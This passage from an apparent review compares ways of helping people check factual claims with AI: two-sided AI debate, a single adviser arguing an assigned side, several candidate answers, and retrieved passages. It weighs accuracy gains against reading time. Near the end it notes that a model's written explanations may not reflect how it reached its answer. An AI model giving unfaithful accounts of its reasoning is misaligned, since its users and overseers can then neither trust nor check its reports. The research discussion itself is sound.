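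Longer debates have had better results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, and could ask questions during the rounds. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when two AI debaters took opposite sides. When a single AI adviser argued for one side, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

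But the adviser argued for a randomly chosen side, so it was wrong about half the time. The results imply that people were right in about 84% of cases with a correct adviser and 37% with a wrong one. At those rates, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would have led to more accurate judgments than the debate. Each session also took about 11 minutes, which is a long time for one claim.

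In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, debate unfamiliar scientific topics. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single advocate did not improve it. The debate helped people correct mistaken beliefs, but their final accuracy, which fits 53 correct answers from 92 people, was not clearly better than guessing between two statements.

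In both debate experiments, the single AI argued for an assigned side. An ordinary aid would argue for the answer it considered most likely, so these results don't show that two-sided arguments are better than a normal verdict. Carro and colleagues also note that, in earlier studies, debate helped most when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Arguments may be useful mainly for the facts they contain, which retrieved passages can supply more directly.

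Offering several answers has a similar weakness if the model has no good source for them. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) showed people up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale that the model had written without searching the web. On one set of factual questions, accuracy was 26 points lower with this help than without any, although the comparison was not randomised.

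### Reading time and selective evidence

The clearest drawback of passages is the time they take to read. At the speeds in the 2023 experiment, checking 100 claims would take more than four hours with passages and about an hour and 40 minutes with a verdict and explanation. The gap was smaller when Irons and colleagues showed only three paragraphs. People took 33 seconds per answer with the paragraphs, 25 with the explanation and 46 with the whole article.

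Showing people fewer paragraphs from an article saves time but may leave something out. People shown three paragraphs accepted only 64.7% of answers, although about 70% were right. They were especially reluctant to accept lists and summaries, which drew on several parts of an article. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected answers when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm them.

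Missing evidence can also lead people to accept a false claim. One claim in the 2023 experiment was that the Bee Gees had toured 11 times. A participant who found only a couple of tours in the passages guessed that it was true, even though the accompanying explanation correctly labeled it false.

A passage can be accurate and still mislead. One claim that Warren and colleagues used, that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build, came from a meme that had cut a quotation short. The full quotation said that this might be true of a badly placed windmill, but that one on a good site could generate that much energy within three years. An aid that retrieved only the first half would quote a real source accurately but support a false conclusion. DeepMind's checker guaranteed word-for-word quotes, but this wouldn't prevent such a mistake.

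Knowing the source can help people judge a passage, and participants in that experiment often asked for it. The researchers had left sources out so that people's opinions of particular publishers wouldn't affect the results. Some participants looked for other signs of quality and put more trust in passages with statistics, which would make it easy to mislead them with a few well-chosen numbers.

Written explanations are selective too, and, as Lane and colleagues pointed out, they may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Sun (2026) calls such explanations unfaithful in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the same experiment. Unfaithfulness matters less for a passage, because the reader can compare it with the claim without knowing how the model reasoned. But the reader still can't see what the search left out. A link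 to the full source would help, but reading it would take up the time that the passages were supposed to save.
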